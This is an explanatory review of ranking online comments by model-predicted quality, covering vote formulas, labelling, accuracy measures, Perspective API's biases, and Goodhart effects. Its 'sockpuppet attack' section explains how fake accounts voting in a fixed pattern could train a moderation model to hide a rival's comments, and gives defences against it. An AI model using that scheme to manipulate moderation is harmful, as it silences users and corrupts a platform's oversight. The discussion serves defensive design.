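# Ranking online comments by predicted quality and its effects on discussion

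## How comment ranking works and what it is meant to achieve

Comment ranking sets the order in which readers see the comments under a post or article. News sites, social networks and discussion forums need it because a popular page collects more comments than anyone will read. The simplest methods sort by time. Others sort by social feedback, meaning readers' visible reactions, such as likes, votes and replies. Some platforms now also sort by predicted quality, a model's estimate of how good a comment is. The model learns to make this estimate from examples that people have judged. It is still unclear whether a platform can make this estimate the goal of its ranking without harming the discussion.

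### Why the order matters

Comment threads are often too long for most readers to finish. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) reports that articles in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard drew an average of 205 comments in the autumn of 2022, though the median was only 79. It cites earlier research in which users of some platforms viewed only 3% of the comments, and other research in which most users never changed the site's default sorting. Most people therefore see comments only in the default order.

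Position alone has a large effect on how much attention an item gets. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, showed people a list of science stories, in a different random order for each person, and asked them to recommend the interesting ones. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower in the list. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 participants screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%, yet participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choice. Their ratings of a post's quality did not change with its rank, so order seems to affect what people notice more than how they judge it.

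Both experiments used stories or posts, which, unlike comments, stand alone. Data on comments suggest the same effect, though less clearly. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) examined 61 million comments on the website of the Guardian, a British newspaper, and found that earlier comments received more upvotes and replies on average. They attributed this to exposure, since the site showed the oldest comments first. They also write that most readers never go past the first page of comments, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

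A platform can change what people write by reordering comments, without deleting any. *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online* (Yadin, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people who saw uncivil comments at the top or bottom of a list were more likely to post uncivil comments themselves. Uncivil comments in the middle of the list had no significant effect.

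### The main ordering rules

Sorting by time ignores what a comment contains. Showing the oldest comments first rewards speed, and Risch and Krestel describe users who skip the article to be the first to comment on it. Showing the newest first puts every comment at the top briefly, regardless of its quality, until later ones push it down. Sorting by time appeals to news sites partly because it gives no one a reason to collect fake votes.

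Sorting by net votes, upvotes minus downvotes, ranks comments by readers' opinions. In *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, described this as its default order for answers. But net votes grow with the size of the audience. In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009), the software developer Evan Miller compared an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The first has 60% approval and the second 55%, but the second ranks higher because it has 1,000 net votes and the first has 200. Sorting by the share of positive votes has the opposite problem, because an item with two positive ratings out of two ranks above one with 100 out of 101.

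Miller's remedy was to sort by the lower end of the Wilson score interval, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It asks how low the true share of positive votes could plausibly be, given the votes so far:

lower bound = [ p + z²/(2n) − z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share of positive votes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. For a comment with 8 positive votes out of 10, the numerator is 0.992 − 0.314 = 0.678, the denominator is 1.384, and the score is 0.49. For a comment with 60 positive votes out of 80, the numerator is 0.774 − 0.098 = 0.676, the denominator is 1.048, and the score is 0.65. The second comment ranks higher, although its share of positive votes is lower (75% against 80%), because chance has less effect on the share when there are more votes. A comment whose only vote is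 positive scores 0.21.

Reddit adopted this method in 2009 under the name "Best". When the cartoonist Randall Munroe explained it to Reddit's users, he said that a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The formula gives the first comment a score of 0.62 and the second 0.54, whereas ranking by net votes would put the second comment first.

The Wilson bound solves the problem of small samples, but it treats the votes so far as a fair sample of the votes that all readers would cast, which they usually are not. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, model the chance that a vote is positive as depending on the answer's quality, its length relative to the others, the share of positive votes already on display, and where the site shows the answer. If the last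 two matter, more votes only narrow the confidence interval around a number that partly reflects earlier votes and placement. The formula also ignores time. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source forum program, call it inadequate for that reason, since early comments collect the votes and newer ones stay at the bottom where nobody sees them.

Lerman and Hogg observed this kind of lock-in when they sorted stories by the number of recommendations so far. The order mostly froze after about 50 participants. They ran that condition twice with separate groups, and among the most appealing stories, votes in the two runs were not reliably related. Moving the most recently recommended story to the top made vote counts reflect the stories' real appeal more closely, but sorting by popularity was better at putting appealing stories in front of people. The right ranking rule may therefore depend on whether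 the goal is to learn which items are good or to show people good items now.

With editors' picks, a publication's staff, rather than voters, select a few comments and display them prominently, usually at the top of the thread. This rewards whatever the staff value, but it takes up their time.

Ranking by predicted engagement uses a forecast of votes instead of the votes themselves. Risch and Krestel trained a neural network on the text of Guardian comments to separate those that drew unusually many upvotes or replies for their position in the thread from those that drew unusually few. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model can score a comment as soon as it is posted, which removes the "cold start" problem, in which a comment without votes stays low in the ranking and so never gets any. It still ranks highly whatever readers react to, which on the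 Guardian's site included jokes and mentions of the Labour party, the party most of the paper's readers supported.

Ranking by predicted quality also scores a comment when it arrives, but the model is trained to predict a human judgement, called the target judgement, instead of clicks. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, took this approach in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). Three to ten raters marked whether each training comment was constructive, and if six out of ten said yes, the comment got the label 0.6. Ranking by the model's score therefore favours comments similar to those that raters approved of, whether or not the readers of a thread like them.

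Platforms mix these rules. In *Making Public Comments More Meaningful*, Facebook product manager Justine Shen says the company combines checks for spam-like behaviour, surveys of what people want to see, likes and replies, and the post author's choices. The layout of replies also affects where a comment appears. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) notes that Reddit's "Best" sorts each comment only against others at the same level under the same parent, so a dull reply to a popular comment can appear far above a good comment that started its own branch. By default, Reddit also showed only the top 200 comments.

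### What counts as quality

A ranking system needs a definition of a good comment, which depends on what the platform wants from its comment section. Yahoo! JAPAN says in its comment policy that exposure to other people's opinions should give readers a deeper, more many-sided understanding of the news. A platform that mainly wants to prevent abuse will define a good comment differently.

The most detailed definition of comment quality in research is constructiveness, which means that a comment is reasoned and relevant. Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura (2019), in *Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments*, require that a comment relate to the article, not be slander, and do at least one of four things: try to start a discussion, make an objective point backed by fact, offer a new idea or insight, or report a rare experience. Civility is a narrower standard, and people disagree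 about it because a tone that one reader finds normal can strike another as rude. A civil comment can also lack substance. "Great!" is civil, as Fujita and colleagues point out, but no use at the top of a thread. Other researchers assess how informative a comment is, for example by counting the people and places it names or measuring the variety of its vocabulary.

A comment can also be considered good because readers like it or because editors choose it, and these groups often disagree. Böwing and Gildersleve cite a study of the New York Times in which only 17.2% of comments made both the readers' and the editors' lists. Readers favoured direct, confrontational comments on their own side, while editors favoured articulate, conciliatory ones. Popularity can also be unrelated to constructiveness. Fujita and colleagues compared crowd workers' judgements of comments on Yahoo! JAPAN's news site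 with a score based on likes and dislikes, and found almost no correlation (−0.0036).

Last, a comment can be good for the thread as a whole, and adding up the other scores doesn't measure this. Suppose three comments score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 and all make the same argument, while a fourth scores 0.70 and makes a different one. The first three have the highest total, but a reader with time for only three comments learns more if the fourth replaces one of them. A comment's value also depends on the comments around it. For example, a correction is useful below the error it corrects but confusing elsewhere.

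Yahoo! JAPAN was already ranking comments partly by predicted constructiveness when it found that comments with similar content sometimes filled the top places. In April 2023 it announced another model that groups similar comments and shows a representative of each group near the top. The company also worried that a row of similar comments could make one opinion look like the correct majority view and draw in more posts of the same kind, some of them more extreme.

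Threads also change as they grow. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) tracked the first 50 comments in Reddit threads and found that the tone worsened, comments grew shorter, and people referred less often to themselves and their own experience. These changes may be partly due to different people joining later. A score for a single comment does not capture them, whatever their cause.

### What studies measure

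Studies of comment ranking look at five kinds of outcome, and a result on one of them tells little about the rest.

| Outcome | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Number of comments | Comments written per reader or per post |
| Who writes | The mix of authors, for instance by gender, politics or how often they comment |
| Content of the comments | Reasoning, evidence, civility, length |
| Range of views | Number of different positions in the thread or near the top |
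| Readers' experience | Survey answers about respect, trust and interest |

Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret the measures. *Fostering Collective Discourse* (2025) treats comment length as a sign of engagement, while other work treats it as a sign of quality.

A study of comment quality can score the comments a reader is shown (viewed quality) or the comments the reader then writes (response quality). A new ranking changes viewed quality immediately because it reorders existing comments, but response quality changes only if people behave differently.

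Even then, average quality can rise either because people write better comments or because the mix of people commenting changes. Suppose 50 careful commenters each post one comment scoring 0.7 and 50 careless ones each post one scoring 0.3, for an average of 0.5. If half of the careless group stops commenting, the average rises to 0.57, although nobody has written a better comment. This change in who comments is called selective turnout. Commenters already differ from readers as a group. At Der Standard, women make up 45% of online readers but only 20% of active commenters. A platform might reasonably want a ranking to raise average quality only by leading people to write with more care, not by driving some of them away.

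A study of comment ranking can use a model's quality scores to order comments, as in Jigsaw's re-ranking of news comments, or to grade comments ordered by another method. Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, used scores only for grading, to compare a Facebook ranking based on social feedback with newest first. Liu and colleagues likewise ranked answers by votes, corrected for the effects of position and earlier votes, and then had the language model GPT-4o judge whether the better answers ranked highest.

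Evidence that a score works well for measuring comment quality does not show that it works well for ranking comments. When a score is used only to compare two rankings, its errors do limited harm as long as they affect both about equally. Errors matter more when the score sets the order, because the comments it overrates move to the top, where most of the reading happens, and authors who notice what ranks highly can write more of it. Sorting by a score also guarantees that the top comments score higher on it, so reporting this result does not show that the ranking helped. Evidence that it did has to come from another source, such as independent human ratings or the comments that readers go on to write.

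## How models learn to score comments and how far their scores can be trusted

Developers building a model to score comments choose a judgement for it to predict, such as whether people find a comment constructive, and collect comments labelled with that judgement. They decide which information about each comment the model can use, fit it to most of the examples and test it on the rest. The resulting score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the quality the platform cares about, and each of these steps can introduce errors.

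### Building a model

The quality a model is trained to score should reflect what the platform values, but the model also has to be able to predict it. For *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Jigsaw chose constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories because its models predicted them better than the other qualities it tried, which were compassion, nuance, similarity and respect. A platform that chooses its targets this way may promote whatever qualities are easiest to detect.

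The model's inputs can include the comment's text, its author's history, its context and the social feedback it has received. *Supporting Comment Moderators in Identifying High Quality Online News Comments* (Park, Sachar and colleagues, 2016) presents CommentIQ, a tool that helps newspaper staff find comments to highlight. Six of its twelve measures describe the comment: its length, its reading difficulty, its votes, its similarity to the article, its similarity to earlier comments, and how often it uses words such as "I" that suggest personal experience. The other six describe the author's record, such as how often editors have highlighted that person's earlier comments.

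Social feedback, such as votes, is a risky input for a model that scores comments. Park and colleagues left out vote counts when they trained CommentIQ on the New York Times's editors' picks, because a comment may have many votes as a result of being picked. A model with access to the counts could learn to recognise picks by the votes they received after selection, which wouldn't help it score a comment that someone has just posted.

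Training adjusts a model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In CommentIQ, training only sets the weight of each measure in a sum, and moderators can change the weights afterwards. Jigsaw's models are versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, that Jigsaw trained further on its labelled comments. They take only the comment's text as input.

### Measuring accuracy

Developers test a model on labelled comments it wasn't trained on. One common measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good comment scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three good comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The good comment scores higher in four of the six possible good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Jigsaw's models reached 0.857 for constructiveness, 0.873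 for curiosity and 0.957 for personal stories.

Even when a model has a high AUC, most of the comments it puts at the top of a thread can be bad, because good comments are often rare. A model that gives the same high score to 80% of good comments and 10% of the others, and the same low score to the rest, has an AUC of 0.85. In a thread of 1,000 comments, 20 of them good, it gives the high score to 16 good comments and 98 others, so only 14% of the high-scoring comments are good.

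NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) deals with this by comparing a ranking to the best possible one, with more weight on the top places. In the simplest version, a good comment counts for 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, and a bad comment counts for 0. If a thread has two good comments and the model puts them first and third, the total is 1.5. The best possible total is 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92. If the model put them second and third, the NDCG would be 0.69. NDCG@5 counts only the top five places.

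An NDCG score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Is This Post Persuasive?* (Wei, Liu and Li, 2016) ranked the first ten comments in threads on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and compared the rankings with the votes each comment eventually received. A random order had an NDCG@5 of 0.44. A model that used surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached 0.56, which was lower than the 0.60 from leaving the comments in the order they were posted. A model that used all the available information, including replies and the author's reputation, reached 0.69.

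### What different labels teach a model

Paid raters can judge any quality a developer asks about, even one that readers seldom reward. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, for example, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers mark about 44,000 comments as healthy or unhealthy and note whether each was hostile or had any of five other faults.

However, raters often disagree about such qualities. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, a project with Jigsaw, ran two pilots with 40 crowdworkers each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the qualities, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the team had refined its definitions.

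For the main dataset, the team hired two small groups of raters, trained them together and met them every week to discuss difficult examples. The raters labelled 11,973 news comments for reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage, which cost well over a dollar per comment in wages. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues report higher agreement than with traditional methods. But people who discuss their labels every week may converge on a reading that other readers don't share. The team also asked raters to take the commenter's perspective, so the labels may reflect what the commenter meant more than how an opponent would react.

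The choice of raters also affects the labels. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a rater calls a comment toxic are 1.64 times as high if the rater identifies as LGBTQ+, other things being equal. If a non-LGBTQ+ rater had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 41% chance.

Editors' picks reflect a publication's own standards and need no extra labelling, since staff choose them anyway. But staff pick only a few comments per article, which leaves many good comments with the same label as bad ones. Park and colleagues trained CommentIQ on 94 picks and 1,574 other comments. It found 60% of the picks, but only 13% of the comments it selected were picks, compared with 6% for choosing at random. With so few examples, the 60% is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 21% to 99%). Park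 and colleagues considered the model's performance good enough for a starting order that moderators could adjust, and the seven moderators who tried the tool were generally positive about it.

A recommender for the Dutch news site NU.nl predicts picks much better. The site's moderators pick fewer than 2% of comments to pin to the top of the thread. The developers trained several models on threads from 2020, then tested them on later threads from that year and on threads from 2023, mostly about other topics.

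| Information the model used | NDCG@5 in 2020 | NDCG@5 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How often moderators had featured the author | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Text only, read by a Dutch language model | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Author's record, likes, replies, timing, length and relevance | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus the words in the comment | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The text-only model failed when the news changed. The best model held up because it relied mainly on a comment's likes and on how often moderators had featured its author. Both may partly reveal whether moderators featured the comment. Featured comments are pinned to the top, which is likely to bring them more likes, and the developers seem to have calculated each author's record over the whole dataset, which could include the decision the model had to predict.

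A separate test with four of the site's moderators is therefore more informative. They chose comments to feature from shuffled lists, where half the comments were the model's top choices and half were random comments from the same threads. Of the comments they chose, 64% were the model's top choices, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but much less impressive than an NDCG of 0.89. The moderators also did not choose 42% of the comments that NU.nl had originally featured, so even a model that perfectly predicted past picks would often select different comments than moderators would today.

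Platforms also have records of which comments their moderators removed or approved. Researchers can usually see only the removals, so they treat everything still online as acceptable. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, tested this shortcut using logs that 49 Reddit communities had made public. Models trained to separate removed comments from unreviewed ones were 74% accurate at that task, but only 58% accurate at separating removed comments from approved ones. They recognised only 46% of the approved comments, slightly worse than chance. Approved comments were often angry or vulgar, like removed ones, but had the highest votes of the three groups. A model trained this way learns to spot heated discussion, much of which moderators want to keep.

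Votes and replies are plentiful, but they depend on a comment's position. To correct for this, Risch and Krestel used only the first ten comments under each Guardian article and calculated each comment's share of the ten comments' votes. They then compared that share with the shares of comments in the same position under other articles. A third comment with 20% of the votes counts as good only if third comments usually get less.

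This correction removes the advantage of posting early, but votes and replies still measure different things. Jokes on the Guardian's site drew votes but few replies, while comments that generalised about "people" drew many replies but few votes. A model trained on replies might therefore promote comments that readers mainly want to argue with.

A developer can also describe the target judgement to a large language model in words, without training labels, as Liu and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o judge the quality of answers. This makes the definition easy to change but gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues raise this concern in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) about Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models that check text against a written policy. They add that developers track versions of these instructions no more carefully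 than they tracked versions of older models. They recommend that anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity publish the instructions and settings.

A language model used as a judge still needs to be checked against human labels. Since people disagree, the fair test is whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree among themselves. If raters barely agree on an attribute, a model that closely matches one of them will match the others badly. Stability has to be tested separately, for example by rewording the instructions, scoring the same comments again and checking whether the same ones rank highest. Paying raters is mostly a one-off expense, while a language model costs money for every comment it scores, and more if it has to read the rest of the thread each time.

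### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score text. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Its main score is for toxicity, and others cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions were looser, since a comment could count as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

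In 2024 Jigsaw added scores for bridging attributes, features of text thought to help people talk across divides. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists some of the definitions. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person or idea better. Compassion means showing concern or support for other people's feelings. Affinity means referring to shared interests, motivations or outlooks, and nuance means including several points of view.

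Bridging scores suit ranking better than toxicity scores because a comment must contain something of value to score high, whereas sorting by low toxicity can put an empty but harmless comment first. However, a comment can still score high by showing the outward signs of a quality such as curiosity without the quality itself. When Jigsaw tried its earlier curiosity model in a survey experiment, one participant felt that the comments it ranked highly were rhetorical questions.

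Perspective also scores each text without taking into account who is speaking, whom they are addressing or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, point out this limitation and report that it scored only the first 501 characters, or roughly 85 words, so an insult at the end of a long comment would not affect the score.

The toxicity scores are also easy to misread, because Jigsaw scaled them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean about a 17% chance, other things being equal. This matters if a platform hides everything above a fixed score or adds several scores together, but not if it ranks by toxicity alone, because the order stays the same.

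Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access after February, and it is not offering existing users direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying them. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative for toxicity, learned from data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

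### Known errors

Models often use length as a shortcut. On the Guardian's comments, a model given only the word count was right 61% of the time for votes and 63% for replies, compared with about 70% for Risch and Krestel's neural network. Comments that drew unusually many votes averaged 76 words, while those that drew unusually few averaged 44. In Jigsaw's survey experiment, the constructiveness ranking tended to show the longest comments, and many participants disliked them, including one who found it "a little exhausting to read it all."

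A model can also favour short comments. CommentIQ learned to score longer comments lower, whereas at NU.nl the featured comments were about twice as long as the rest (100 words against 46). CommentIQ's measure of personal experience also favoured one-line comments containing "I", because it measured words like "I" as a share of the text. Some moderators fixed this by giving more weight to length. Tests of a quality model should therefore compare it with sorting by length, since a complex model may add little.

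Errors about identity and dialect are more harmful because they affect some groups more than others. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. The model therefore learned to associate those words with toxicity. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues also found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. Some classifiers also mistake replies that oppose hate speech for hate speech, which could penalise people who describe or challenge racism.

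The errors vary by language too. Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Small errors of this kind can do more damage in ranking than in moderation. If a site removes comments that score above 0.9 for toxicity, wrongly adding 0.05 to a comment's score usually changes nothing. In a crowded thread sorted by that score, the same error could push the comment below dozens of others, where few people would read it. Most of the evidence on dialect concerns toxicity scores. Bridging scores may behave differently, but they would have a similar problem if raters recognised good reasoning more readily in standard English.

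### How well the remedies work

Giving a model more context can improve its accuracy, but it can also bring back problems that predicted quality was supposed to solve. When Wei and colleagues gave their model information about how a thread developed, information about replies became more useful than information about the arguments once the thread had more than 20 comments. But a ranking that waits for replies has the cold start problem again. An author's history is available immediately, but it favours people who have already done well. At NU.nl, people who wrote featured comments had an average of 6% of their comments featured, compared with 0.5% for people who wrote other comments, so a model that uses this history would put a newcomer with an equally good comment at a disadvantage.

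Adding raters makes a label depend less on any one person's opinion, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. Clearer definitions improved agreement in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' pilots, though even the best alpha, 0.43, was far from full agreement. Hartmann and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as information, so that a score shows how much people agree about a comment. Unlike a yes-or-no label, such a score could let a ranking treat a comment that nearly everyone finds constructive differently from one that divides readers.

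Better training data has helped in some cases. Samory found that models trained on comments that moderators had approved were 66% accurate at telling approved comments from removed ones, compared with 58% for models trained on unreviewed comments. For researchers who cannot see approvals, Samory tried using only the unreviewed comments with the worst votes. This raised the share of approved comments that the models recognised from 46% to 54%, but overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Jigsaw ran a public competition with about 2 million comments to find better ways of handling identity terms, but later studies still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ+ content.

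Retraining keeps a model up to date with new topics and slang, but it also changes what a score means. Jigsaw updated Perspective without version numbers or a public list of changes. When researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. On a platform that ranks by such a score, an update could reorder threads even if nobody had written anything new. To separate the effects of an update from changes in what people write, the platform would have to keep the old model and score the same comments with both versions.

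## What theory predicts when a ranking optimises a learned score

Researchers in machine learning and economics have studied when errors in a score stay harmless and when ranking by the score makes them worse. They mostly use mathematical models rather than data from comment sections, so their results show what can happen under stated conditions, not how often those conditions hold.

### Virtual moderation

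In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "virtual moderation", probably the strongest design for ranking by predicted quality. A trusted moderator judges a small share of the comments. A model learns to predict those judgements from inputs that include readers' votes, and the site applies its predictions to all the other comments.

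The model uses votes only as evidence of what the moderator would decide. Suppose the moderator would keep 80% of comments and hide the rest. One reader upvotes 80% of the comments the moderator would keep and 20% of those the moderator would hide. An upvote from this reader raises the chance that the moderator would keep a comment from 80% to 94%. An upvote from someone who upvotes half of each group leaves the chance at 80%. Upvotes from a reader who reliably upvotes comments the moderator would hide are also useful, because the model can count them against a comment.

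Partisans can push a comment up a thread sorted by votes, but under this system they therefore lose that influence if their votes don't match the moderator's judgement. The system also depends less on the comment's text than most quality models do. Christiano expected readers' behaviour to be the main useful signal, partly because people can learn to game features of the text. Language models are far better at analysing text now than in 2016, but commenters can still change what they write to game the score.

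The design has two limits even without an attacker. It needs readers to react before it can predict much, so the cold start problem returns. It also applies one person's taste to every thread. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) notes that judgements about how to improve a discussion are inherently subjective and therefore hard to model. Christiano suggested that the system could eventually give each reader a personal view of the discussion. That would reduce the moderator's power, but readers would no longer all see the same thread.

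### Predicting careful judgements from quick ones

Virtual moderation works best if the moderator judges carefully, which takes time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested a way to save some of that time by training models to predict slow judgements, using many quick judgements and few slow ones of the same questions. Likes and votes are similar quick judgements. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford University, describes the project's quick judgements as noisy labels for the slow ones on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

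The volunteers did two tasks. In one, they estimated quantities to answer questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer during the next minute and again during the following three minutes. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with up to eight minutes in total and access to a search engine. They gave their answers as probabilities, and the researchers measured how far the models' predictions were from people's final answers.

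| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained on all available slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, with 97% of slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |

About two-thirds of the improvement over guessing remained after nearly all the slow judgements were removed, which is encouraging for a site with little moderator time. But the improvement was small even before that, especially for political statements, the task closer to judging comments.

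Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models could not learn much from the questions' wording. Better language models may have eased the second problem. The researchers also could not reliably tell differences between people from noise, so the models gained little from knowing who had answered. This third problem matters more for virtual moderation, which relies on learning whose votes predict the moderator's decisions. Differences in taste may be easier to detect than differences in skill at estimation, but a site would need many votes per person to find out.

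### The sockpuppet attack

In a discussion of virtual moderation on the forum LessWrong, one reader described a way to abuse it. An attacker opens several fake accounts (sockpuppets) and finds or posts comments that the moderator is likely to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, with the first always voting up, the second always voting down, and so on. The model learns to associate this pattern with hidden comments. The attacker then uses the same pattern on a rival's comment to get it hidden. Since the pattern can include upvotes, it need not look like a downvoting campaign.

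Christiano's reply relied on a regret bound, a guarantee that some learning algorithms provide:

total error of the model ≤ total error of the best fixed rule + R(T)

Here T is the number of comments, and the extra error R(T), called regret, grows more slowly than T. One possible fixed rule ignores all the attacker's accounts, so over many comments the model must do almost as well as if it had ignored them too.

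This is correct, but the bound only limits average error. If R(T) is the square root of T, the bound allows 100 extra errors over 10,000 comments, or 1%. If all 100 fall on one person's comments, the attacker has silenced that person without violating the bound. The sockpuppets also make the model more accurate on the comments used to train it, because their votes correctly identify bad ones. Christiano pointed out that total error would probably be lower than if the attacker had posted the same spam without the votes.

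The bound also takes the series of comments as given, but the attack changes what people post. Christiano conceded that attackers have a reason to post large numbers of harmless-looking, low-quality comments, and that this could be fatal in the short term. The critic described a worse version, in which an attacker uses AI to produce so much spam that ordinary readers stop voting on it. The model then has only the sockpuppets' votes to learn from. Distrusting new accounts doesn't help much, because the attacker can create accounts early and wait.

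Christiano argued that someone able to post unlimited spam could ruin the forum anyway. But many attackers want the forum to keep working while they control what gets hidden, which the attack allows and plain spam does not.

Most proposed remedies make attacks harder. A site could charge for new accounts or tie them to real-world identities. Christiano thought honest users could keep up with bad contributions if they made up at least 10% of all users, since each would then have to deal with only about ten.

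Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested adding bets, an idea borrowed from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Commenters would stake money that the moderator would approve of their comment, and others could bet against them. The moderator would review the comments with the most disagreement and settle those bets. Christiano agreed that the stake fixed the security problem, because it makes an attacker pay for every bad comment. Another participant objected that hardly anyone would comment if they had to pay a deposit. Betting also lets moderators, and anyone with influence over them, profit from moderation decisions.

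### Selection and Goodhart's law

Optimising a learned score can produce a bad ranking even if nobody manipulates the score. In his slides for *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans warned that optimising for easily collected signals might work at first, but the results would eventually diverge from what careful judgement would favour. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

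Part of the effect comes from selection alone. A comment can reach the top because it is good, because the model overrated it, or both, so the top comments have usually had some luck with the model. Suppose score and true quality both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal, then for any group of comments chosen by score:

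average quality = r × average score

The top 1% of comments average 2.67 on the score. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.7, they average 0.7 × 2.67 = 1.87 on quality. If commenters then learn to raise their scores without improving their comments, and the correlation falls to 0.3, the top 1% average only 0.80 on quality.

| Comments selected | Average score | Average quality if r = 0.7 | Average quality if r = 0.3 |
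|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 |

Even the weaker score does better than a random order, which would give an average quality of 0, and stricter selection still raises quality. The loss is therefore a shortfall from the quality the platform expected. A platform that tracked only the score would miss this shortfall, because the top 1% of comments would have an average score of 2.67 in both cases.

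The fall from 1.87 to 0.80 also assumes that overall comment quality stays the same. If the ranking led people to write better comments, average quality across the site would have to rise by 1.07 standard deviations to make up the difference. The example treats each comment separately, so it does not account for repetition within a thread.

The score also predicts quality less accurately among the top-scoring comments. If its overall correlation with quality is 0.7, the correlation within the top 1% is only about 0.29, because those comments all have similar scores. The score is therefore much better for finding a group of promising comments than for ordering them. A platform could rotate comments within that group, or choose among them for variety, with little loss of average quality.

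### When the errors are large

Ranking by a learned score gives much worse results when a few comments' scores have very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as true quality plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the link between score and quality among the top items weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, stricter selection can lower the quality of the selected items.

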